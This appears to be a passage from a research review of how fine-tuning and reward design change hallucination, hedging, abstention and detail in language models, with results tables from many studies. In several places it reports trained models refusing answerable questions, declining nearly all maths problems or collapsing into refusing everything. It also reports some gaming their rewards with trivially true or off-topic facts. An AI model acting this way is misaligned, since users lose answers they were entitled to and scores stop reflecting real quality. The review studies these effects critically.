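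Fine-tuning can create this dependence. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training prompt included eight documents, and the researchers varied how many came from the same field as the question. Training with more documents from that field made the models more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer, but less accurate without documents and more likely to go wrong when the documents supported a wrong answer.

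This is the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues observed, but the same reasoning can explain both results. Training lowers the loss in whichever way is easier, so a model can come to rely more on memory when the passages repeat what it already knows, and more on the prompt when they supply what it lacks.

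## Scientific text and fault reports: how tuning changes stated certainty

A model's factual errors do less harm when its wording shows uncertainty. Fine-tuning can change how certain a model sounds as well as how accurate it is. Two experiments from 2026 measured this effect, with different results. In one, a model tuned to write maintenance reports dropped needless hedges and made fewer unsupported claims. In the other, models tuned on scientific text sounded slightly more certain on average, but their facts were no more reliable.

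### Maintenance reports written from a fixed record

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, built a system that detects damage in the bearings of rotating machines. A small neural network takes a few hundredths of a second of vibration data and identifies the fault, with a confidence from 0 to 1. It also estimates the fault's characteristic frequency, which engineers can calculate independently from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed. A close match between the two values supports the diagnosis. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then turns these results into a written report and makes no diagnosis of its own.

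The researchers prepared 498 records and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a report for each. About 10% of the records came from wrong diagnoses, which they included so that the model would learn to express doubt. They held back 200 of the pairs for testing and compared the tuned model with three untuned versions of the same model:

- The first received a 28-token prompt that stated the task. The tuned model used this prompt too.
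- The second received about 1,100 tokens of detailed rules, including a ban on unsupported content.
- The third received the same rules and one example report.

| | Short prompt | Detailed rules | Rules and an example | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an unsupported claim | 18% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Reports with a fabricated quantity | 10% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Recommendations that fit the evidence | 26% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

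Raters judged all three measures without knowing which version had produced each report. A second rater checked the first two counts, but the paper describes no such check for the third. Every version reported the record's figures correctly, and the fabrications were additions, such as estimates of how much longer a bearing would last. Finding no fabrications in 200 reports is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

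Chen and colleagues' third measure is calibration, meaning that a recommendation is as firm as the evidence justifies. The untuned versions failed mostly by recommending further checks when the network's confidence was above 0.99 and the estimated frequency was within 5% of the expected one. In one such case, the confidence was 1.0 and the estimate was 74.63 Hz against an expected 76.32 Hz. The untuned model with detailed rules still recommended further verification, while the tuned model recommended scheduling the repair.

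The network's error rates show why that hedge was unnecessary. On one large test set, when the network reported a fault and its frequency estimate was within 5 Hz of the expected value, it was wrong in 5 of 14,315 cases, or about one in 2,900. When the estimate was more than 20 Hz off, it was wrong in 205 of 1,339 cases, or about one in seven.

#### Did the hedges follow the evidence?

It is unclear from the 96% score whether the tuned model hedged when it should have. Of its 200 recommendations, 192 were calibrated and eight were not. If 20 of the test records contained weak evidence, the model must have hedged properly on at least 12 of them. If only eight or fewer records contained weak evidence, a model that always recommended firm action could have scored as well. Chen and colleagues do not split the results by strength of evidence, so the tuned model may have learned when to hedge or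 just to hedge less.

The share of wrong diagnoses cannot be used to estimate the share of weak records, because a wrong diagnosis can come with a record that looks strong. In the same test data, the network classified 182 samples from damaged bearings as healthy, and its frequency estimates tended to agree with that classification. A report that followed such a record perfectly would state the wrong diagnosis with confidence.

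The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. The training reports came from Claude, a stronger model that had followed the same detailed rules, so the tuned model could imitate Claude's judgment about when to hedge. The prompt for the best untuned version included only one example, which could not show both a firm report and a cautious one. A prompt with an example of each might have narrowed the gap.

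In a blind comparison, three specialists preferred the tuned reports to those from the detailed rules. Across 100 pairs, they gave the tuned reports 4.50 out of 5 for technical accuracy and the others 3.54. The tuned reports also scored higher for how specific and proportionate their recommendations were, at 4.48 against 3.83.

Tuning can also teach a model to explain why an answer is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes models tuned to explain both a diagnosis and what makes it uncertain. The untuned models averaged 0.017 for explaining uncertainty, and the tuned ones scored between 0.214 and 0.245. Tuning also raised scores for explaining the diagnosis by 25% to 44%.

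### Scientific paragraphs written from memory

The maintenance model always had a record to follow, but Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested models without giving them any source. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, contains 2,500 concepts, divided equally among engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each of 18 models wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on every concept and then listed references. Seven of the models had been tuned on scientific data, and the researchers compared each with the general model it came from.

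They looked for three kinds of failure:

- **Unverifiable claims.** Software checked the claims in each paragraph, usually against the review article that had supplied the concept. For eight models, it also checked them against web searches.
- **Overclaiming.** One program rated how certain each sentence sounded, from 1 to 6. The researchers also averaged the log-probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, and treated this as the model's internal certainty.
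- **Wrong attribution.** Software looked up each reference in CrossRef, a register of publications, to see whether it existed.

The table gives the effect of scientific tuning on each pair as Cohen's *d*, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Negative values mean the tuned model scored lower.

| Tuned model | Supported claims | Certainty of wording | Internal certainty | Genuine references |
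|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | −0.24 | −0.18 | −1.50 | −0.14 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | −0.28 | −0.09 | +0.28 | −0.15 |
| S1-Base 8B | −0.30 | +0.53 | −1.80 | −0.47 |
| S1-Base 32B | −0.26 | +0.15 | +1.44 | −0.51 |
| SciTulu 7B | +0.02 | +0.31 | −1.35 | −0.39 |
| SciTulu 70B | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.89 | −0.49 |

The paper treats the differences of 0.03 or less as not significant. By this measure, no tuned model's claims were better supported, and five models' claims were slightly less well supported. In the web check, which covered only three of the pairs, OpenScholar improved by 0.11, SciLitLLM 7B fell by 0.20, and SciTulu 70B barely changed.

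All seven tuned models scored lower for references, partly because some of them listed fewer. The score penalises a model for listing fewer than five genuine references as well as for inventing them, so a lower score does not always mean more invented references. Two genuine references and no false ones would score only 0.57 out of 1. SciTulu 70B listed 2.1 references on average, compared with 5.1 for its base model. S1-Base 32B gave no usable references for 304 of the 2,500 concepts, compared with three for its base model.

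The models almost never declined to write the paragraph. Some wrote less, but they were no more accurate. SciLitLLM 14B averaged 116 words, compared with 151 for its base model, and a smaller share of its claims was supported.

#### Firm wording and internal doubt

As a group, the tuned models used slightly firmer language than the general models but had lower internal certainty. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This would be worrying, because readers would lose the cautious wording that warns them when a model's certainty is low.

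But only two of the seven pairs, S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B, show both changes. The larger versions of both models became firmer in their wording and more certain internally, while SciLitLLM 7B fell on both measures. The group result depends partly on two Llama 2 models that have unusually high internal certainty and belong to none of the seven pairs. When each model's average score counts equally, leaving those two out shrinks the gap in internal certainty from 0.032 to 0.013. The paired results suggest that stated and internal certainty can change separately, with no consistent direction.

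The changes in wording were also tiny. The largest, for S1-Base 8B, was an increase from 4.85 to 4.91 on the six-point scale. This increase has a moderate effect size only because the scores hardly varied between paragraphs.

Internal certainty is also a rough measure. The average probability per token fell from about 91% for the base model of S1-Base 8B to about 87% after tuning, but this probability depends on phrasing as well as facts. If a model could state the same fact in five ways, each wording will have a lower probability than if there were only one. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure is fully established as a test of overclaiming.

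#### How well the scores match human judgment

To check the scores for unverifiable claims, two people in each field judged a total of 958 claims from two general models. They often disagreed about whether a claim was factual (kappa 0.30), most of all in the arts and humanities (0.06). The web check agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with each other (0.27), but the judges had seen the same search results as the software. The review-article check agreed with the judges hardly more than by chance (0.05).

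The "supported claims" column in the table uses that weaker check. Random errors are unlikely to cause a fall in five pairs, but a systematic error could, for example if the tuned models made true but specialised claims that a single review article did not cover. The reference check is more dependable, since it correctly judged 90% of 115 references that a person verified. The researchers did not compare either certainty measure with human judgments.

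### A test for useful hedges

A hedge lowers the stated certainty of a claim without removing the claim. "The outer ring is probably damaged, although the frequency is 25 Hz from the expected value" gives an engineer something to check and a reason for doubt. "The bearing may need attention" contains no diagnosis. The first statement is accurate if the evidence is weak. But if a model writes "probably" whether the evidence is weak or strong, readers can't use the word to judge the evidence.

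A useful hedge should therefore be more common on wrong answers than on right ones. To test this, an evaluator grades each claim as if the hedge were absent, and then compares how often the model hedged in each group. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right and 30 wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 7 of 70 (10%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
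| Wrong answers with a hedge | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 18 of 25 (72%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 12 of 75 (16%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

A reviewer who read only the errors would find the two models equally careful. But a hedge from model A is a strong warning, and a hedge from model B tells the reader nothing, because 30% of its answers are wrong with or without one. If *h*_wrong and *h*_right are the shares of wrong and right answers with a hedge, then

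$$\text{odds that a hedged answer is wrong} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{right}} \times \frac{h_{\text{wrong}}}{h_{\text{right}}}$$

For model A the last ratio is 6, which raises the odds of an error from 30:70 to 180:70. For model B it is 1, so the odds stay the same. If tuning removed all hedges from both models, readers would lose the warning on 18 of model A's 30 errors but no information from model B.

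SciFactCheck offers a rough version of this test. Across 15,000 paragraphs from six models, the certainty of the wording had almost no correlation with how well either check supported the claims, so readers could not have used a paragraph's tone to judge its reliability. The certainty score is an average over the whole paragraph, though, so it could miss a well-placed hedge in one sentence. The prompt also asked for only factual claims, which may have discouraged hedging.

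*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) reports that a Gemma model tuned to abstain had an abstention precision of 56.7%, which the paper calls near random.

The test works best for questions with settled answers. If trials of a drug have given mixed results, "it may help" is correct, and an evaluator who removed the hedge before grading would be left with "it helps", which overstates the evidence.

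### Vague answers are rarely counted separately

Few studies of domain tuning put vague or partial answers in a separate category. The Mayo Clinic study counted unusably vague answers as errors, and *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* counted partly correct answers as errors.

An exception is the work of Rakin, Shibly and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering*, who adapted retrieval systems to hotel customer service. They altered passages to include false or misleading information and wrote 90 questions about them, plus ten questions that no passage could answer. Annotators then classified the answers without knowing which system had written them. These are the counts per 100 answers:

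| | Not adapted | Tuned on hotel questions | Retriever adapted | Retriever and writer trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 42 | 43 | 37 |
| Incomplete or lacking detail | 15 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Biased | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hallucinated | 29 | 23 | 20 | 15 |

These results clearly show the hypothesised trade-off. In the system that trained both parts together, hallucinated answers fell by 14, but correct answers fell by 22 and vague or incomplete ones rose by 35. If vague answers score zero, that system outscores the original only when the penalty for a hallucination is more than about 1.6 times the credit for a correct answer. For the system tuned on hotel questions alone, the evidence for a rise in ambiguous answers is much stronger than the evidence for a fall in hallucinations, which chance could explain in a test this small.

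The systems did not learn to decline. Rakin and colleagues report hallucinated answers to all ten questions that had no supporting passage.

On a separate test of ordinary hotel questions, however, the adapted systems matched the reference answer word for word more often than the original system, at 12.5% to 17.4% compared with 4.0%. The altered passages may have contradicted hotel facts that the adapted systems had learned and so muddled their answers, but the study did not test this explanation. It also used BART, a much smaller and older language model than those in use today.

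Precision and recall can be indirect evidence of caution. In *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, three models answered 16 questions about each of 150 biomedical studies. Fine-tuning improved precision in 34 of the 48 comparisons between a tuned and an untuned model, but improved recall in only 17. This pattern would appear if the tuned models gave positive answers less readily. However, the figures do not show how many answers were vague.

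There is too little direct evidence to show that domain tuning generally makes models vaguer. The hotel study shows that it can, but the study covered one field and used a test designed to mislead the models.

### Uneven results on TruthfulQA

A broader comparison of fields shows how much the result can depend on the model. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three small models on healthcare, law or finance and tested them on TruthfulQA. This benchmark has 817 questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers. In the version used here, the score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true options in a list. These are the averages of three training runs:

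| Model | Untuned | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 37.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Gemma lost about seven points after healthcare training and six after finance, while Llama gained about two after law and finance. Scores varied little between training runs, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain Gemma's losses. The smaller changes are less certain, and Paramkusham reports no significance tests. Adding misleading statements and contradictions to the training data changed the scores by no more than about one point.

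TruthfulQA measures little of what the trade-off hypothesis is about. In this version the model writes no answer, so it cannot hedge, decline or be vague. It receives no source, so the score does not measure grounding. The questions also do not test the specialist knowledge in the training data. Paramkusham calls the score "factual calibration", but it does not compare a model's confidence with how often the model is right.

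The study examined written answers in a separate test of 200 harmful requests. Software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but it initially missed those with a curly apostrophe. With this error, Llama appeared to comply with 70.2% of the requests after legal training. The figure was 10.2% once the software recognised both kinds of apostrophe. Tuning can change a model's punctuation and stock phrases, so a keyword count of refusals or hedges may register a change in style as a change in caution.

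## Reinforcement learning that rewards supported answers

Most of the tuned models discussed so far learned by imitating demonstrations, so their answers took on the length and style of their training data. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. How the answers are scored therefore determines the balance between support, detail and caution. If vague answers lose no points, training won't discourage them.

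Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer *i* gets a score *r*_i. Its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r̄* is the group's average score and *s* its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. It also cannot learn from a good answer that it never samples. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values.

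### Why a reward for support favours saying little

Suppose a model could make four claims about a subject, and the chances that the sources support them are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Three simple rewards give these expected scores, if the claims are independent:

| Claims stated | Share of claims supported | +1 if supported, −1 if not | 1 if all are supported, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
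| First two | 0.93 | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| First three | 0.88 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| All four | 0.81 | 2.5 | 0.41 |

A reward for the share of claims that are supported is highest when the model states only the first claim. The all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly. If each supported claim gains one point and each unsupported claim loses one, stating all four is best, because each is more likely than not to be supported. If an unsupported claim lost two points instead, the fourth claim would lower the expected score by 0.2, so the model should leave it out.

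### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested several combinations of rewards on Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were general, such as requests for biographies. Software split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches. If it found support for *F* of an answer's *T* claims, the reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

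The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *B*, which is meant to reward relevance, is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the balance. In the results below, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
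|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward did not make the answers less detailed, although the paper warns that such a reward can. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, since an answer consisting of one supported claim scores only 0.5, while one with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73. Detail fell in an earlier step, when training the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers cut the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

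The answers lost relevance instead. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model in an early run replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, because the model could easily increase its count of facts by including general ones about a related subject.

The relevance reward largely fixed this. The main model, trained with rewards for precision and relevance only, made half as many unsupported claims as the original model and more supported ones, so these averages show no trade-off. But no people checked the answers, and the training reward and the test scores both came from versions of the same claim-checking method.

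### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if a model judge finds no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. The reward gives no credit for detail, so the KL penalty has to keep answers detailed. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

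With a suitable penalty, the method removed mostly false content. Qwen3 8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also declined many more short questions. The published error rates and accuracy on attempts imply these shares for PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

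| Questions | Version | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | Trained | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | Original | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | Trained | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

When the prompt required an answer, the trained model got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA right, slightly more than before training. Training had therefore not removed knowledge, but when the model was allowed to decline, it declined some questions it would have got right. On GPQA, lucky guesses could account for all of those lost correct answers, because the model declined 27.5% of the questions and picking one of four options at random would have been right on about a quarter of them.

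The reward has a weakness as a measure of grounding because the judge checks for contradictions, not support. A claim passes if it is vague or if none of the retrieved pages mentions it.

Rewarding the share of supported claims harmed the quality of general answers more than the all-or-nothing reward did. It lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow everyday requests, from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 53.9. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model rewarded for its share of supported claims had started to write broader statements that were trivially true.

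### Separate scores for wrong and withheld answers

A reward can also treat a refusal as better than an error but worse than a correct answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both errors and refusals. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of general factual questions, with retrieved passages:

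| Version | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated refusals. The model trained with the three-level reward got 3.7 points fewer right and 20.1 points fewer wrong, so it scores higher overall if the penalty for an error is more than about a fifth of the credit for a correct answer. It also answered more questions correctly than the original model. One training run can therefore improve both caution and accuracy, at least when the passages contain useful information.

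Without passages, caution cost more. Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, and its correct answers from 30.6% to 24.9%.

Caution learned through the three-level reward transferred to other subjects better than caution learned through supervised refusal training. Wei and colleagues trained versions of Llama on CRAG with each method, then gave them school maths problems. The version with supervised refusal training declined 91.3% of the problems, and the version with the three-level reward declined 2.7%.

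Rewarding only correctness also suppresses refusals in mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on maths problems, and the models almost stopped declining unanswerable ones. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those. With this change, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 85% of one set of unanswerable problems, compared with 8% without it. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on school problems, and 50% instead of 57% on a small set of competition problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but the tests included no answerable ones, so it may have declined many of those too.

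#### Setting the level of caution

In principle, a developer could choose how cautious a model is by changing the reward for refusing. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with retrieved passages:

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The last step was a poor trade on this test, since errors fell by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1.

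*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found the control much coarser when it repeated the method with five rewards for refusing, from −1 to 0. At −1, where a refusal scores the same as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 they answered far fewer questions, and raising the reward further made little difference.

GRPO's formula may explain part of this. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a hard question, and six are wrong and two are refusals. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gap between the two scores, so each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 whether it earns −0.9 or 0. On questions that the model never gets right, scoring refusals slightly above wrong answers therefore has the same effect as scoring them far above.

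Training can also teach the model to refuse everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that the three-level reward can produce so many refusals early on that some groups contain only refusals. All the scores in such a group are equal, so the model learns nothing from it and cannot recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors, since a penalty that works well in a test may not work as a training reward.

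One suggested remedy is to make the reward for refusing depend on how hard the question is. In *TIAR* (2026), the ideal reward is 1 when all the model's attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

Researchers can mistake a false abstention for a success. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on medical exam questions with an added "I don't know" option. One question asked what a vaccine vial monitor, a heat-sensitive label, indicates. The model chose "I don't know" on the grounds that the question was too vague. The paper presents this as a correct abstention, although the exam lists a correct answer.

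### Ground-GRPO and Trust-Score

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer from supplied documents, cite them, and decline when the documents don't contain the answer. Their method, Ground-GRPO, has two stages. The questions are general and come from the data used for Trust-Align, the method whose models refused more than half of the answerable Minecraft questions.

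Stage 1 uses 300 answerable questions. The model receives 0.5 points for a statement that contains a correct answer. It receives another 0.5 if the statement's citation supports it and loses 0.5 if the citation does not. The model also receives points for following the required format.

Stage 2 uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for deciding correctly whether to answer. Declining an unanswerable question earns up to 1, and attempting an answerable one earns 0.5 even if the answer is wrong. If the model would give one correct, well-cited statement whenever the documents contain the answer, it would earn 1.5 on an answerable question, so answering has the higher expected reward when the question is more than 40% likely to be answerable.

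#### What Trust-Score measures

Trust-Score is the average of three scores:

- **Answer correctness** measures how many of the required facts the answers contain, counting only facts that the documents support.
- **Grounded refusal** is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for declining the others.
- **Citation quality** is an F1 score that is high when the citations support every statement and none is redundant.

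The correctness score is less straightforward than its name suggests. Let *S* be the sum, over answerable questions, of the share of required facts that each answer contains, with a refusal counting as zero. The precision part divides *S* by the number of questions answered, and the recall part divides it by the number answerable. Their harmonic mean is

$$F1_{AC} = \frac{2S}{\text{questions answered} + \text{answerable questions}}$$

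Declining an unanswerable question makes the denominator smaller, so a model can raise its correctness score without giving any more correct facts.

#### A higher score with fewer facts

Sim and colleagues trained versions of three models with and without written reasoning. On the three question sets used in training, Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning went from answering 1–4% of questions to answering all of them. Its refusal scores (39.2, 22.8 and 17.2 out of 100) are those a model gets if it never declines to answer. It may have stopped declining because stage 1 removed its refusals, which left none for stage 2 to reward. Its citation scores ranged from 20.2 to 77.0.

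The fullest results are for a fourth set, ExpertQA, which was not used in training and contains questions from experts in many fields. The published scores imply that about 31% of these questions were answerable. The refusal rates and the share of required facts in the table are also calculated from those scores. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Model | Questions answered | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Required facts given | Trust-Score |
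|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 98% → 98% | 2% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 73% → 68% | 38.1 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 82% → 69% | 21% → 39% | 9% → 16% | 71% → 54% | 40.7 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% → 29% | 2% → 84% | 0% → 43% | 77% → 28% | 39.1 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 83% → 53% | 22% → 57% | 6% → 27% | 73% → 53% | 42.2 → 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 100% | 11% → 0% | 6% → 0% | 70% → 40% | 39.6 → 30.2 |
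| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 98% → 45% | 3% → 65% | 1% → 32% | 68% → 46% | 27.7 → 47.1 |

All six models gave fewer of the required facts after training, even though Trust-Score rose for four of them. The model with the highest Trust-Score, Qwen3 8B without reasoning, declined 43% of the questions it could have answered from the documents and gave only 28% of the required facts. This is a clear case of the hypothesised trade-off, and Trust-Score does not reflect it. For Llama with reasoning, even the correctness score rose, from 33.0 to 38.0, while the share of required facts it gave fell from 68% to 46%.

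Refusals are only part of the cause, because the answers the model did give also became less complete. Among the answerable questions that Qwen3 8B attempted without reasoning, the average answer contained 77% of the required facts before training and 50% after it. Sim and colleagues noticed a similar change in other tests, where models gave only one or two answers although the documents contained more. They suggest that the strict reward made the models conservative. But the published formula does not penalize wrong statements, so the reward for answers does not by itself explain the change.

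#### With and without reasoning

Sim and colleagues recommend reasoning models for this kind of work. On the three main question sets, Ground-GRPO raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points with reasoning and 7.0 without. Reasoning also made the results more consistent. All three reasoning models declined more unanswerable questions after training, while two of the three models without reasoning did not.

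The Qwen3 results are the best evidence because the same model can run with or without reasoning. The Llama comparison is weaker because another company had given its reasoning version additional training. On ExpertQA, reasoning gave the 4B Qwen model a higher Trust-Score after training, but the 8B model scored higher without it. However, the 8B model's answers were far less complete without reasoning, so a user who needs full answers might still prefer the reasoning version.

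A model's final answer does not always follow from its reasoning. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one trained model concluded in its reasoning that it was Josef Bican, with 805, but then replied that it could not find an answer. When the researchers added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the decision to answer, agreement rose by 8% on average, but Trust-Score fell slightly.

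The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. When Sim and colleagues removed it, the models answered nearly every question. On questions that ask for lists, Qwen3 8B's refusal score fell from 68.0 to 22.8, which is the score a model gets if it never declines to answer.

### Clinical notes and financial data

Two studies from narrow domains used rewards that make omissions costly, and both found that support and detail could rise together.

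Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o first listed the facts in each conversation. The reward was the F1 score of the note's claims, with precision measured against the conversation and recall against the listed facts.

| Test | Version | Precision | Recall |
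|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | Original | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Same collection as the training data | Trained | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| A separate collection | Original | 88.6% | 65.2% |
| A separate collection | Trained | 90.8% | 69.7% |

The gains are modest, and the trained model still left out about 30% of the facts. The F1 score weights every fact equally, so a missing allergy lowers it no more than a missing remark about the weather. The same tool supplied the training reward and scored the results. As a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the notes. GPT-5 rated the trained model's notes higher for completeness and brevity and the two versions about equally for factuality, although it counted fewer fabrications in the trained model's notes.

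Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained models to describe financial data from retrieved documents. They split each answer into facts with four parts: an entity such as a company, a measure, a value and a date. One reward falls as the number of incorrect facts rises. In the four-claim example, stating all four claims raises the expected number of errors from 0.05 to 0.75, so this reward alone favours the shortest answer. To counter that, a second reward is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Yin, Hu and colleagues also tested training without this second reward.

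| Model and test | Measure | Original | Error reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, public stock data | Faithfulness (0–100) | 86.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| | Facts per answer | 13.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, public stock data | Faithfulness (0–100) | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| | Facts per answer | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, company's own data | Faithfulness (0–100) | 90.2 | 91.9 | 93.3 |
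| | Facts per answer | 10.8 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, company's own data | Faithfulness (0–100) | 80.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| | Facts per answer | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

On the public data, rewarding only the absence of errors made the answers more faithful and less detailed, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. The second reward restored the detail without lowering faithfulness. On the company's data, detail rose slightly even without the second reward, so a reward that favours brevity does not always reduce detail.

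The count of facts includes incorrect ones and does not show whether an answer includes the facts a reader needs. Yin and colleagues found that 55% of the errors left after training were omissions of dates that the documents contained. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with that of Li and Liu's financial models, which learned from example summaries and invented sums of money in most of the summaries they wrote.

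### When another model sets the score

These rewards often depend on a model to judge the answers, and untrained judges can favour shorter ones. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, asked 14 models to choose the better of two answers to general questions with supplied passages. The models did little better than chance, and most favoured the shorter answer. One reason is that the researchers scored each answer by its total log-probability, which falls with every additional token and so puts longer answers at a disadvantage.

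The team then built a test from questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, balanced for length, improved the judges' accuracy by up to 25.6 points.

Their ranking of answers has its own bias toward caution. For answerable questions, it compares two answers on whether they attempt the question, then on support, correctness and completeness, in that order, and stops at the first difference. A fully supported answer therefore ranks above a complete answer with one unsupported side remark, even if the supported answer omits an essential exception or reaches the wrong conclusion. A model trained with such a judge would learn those priorities.

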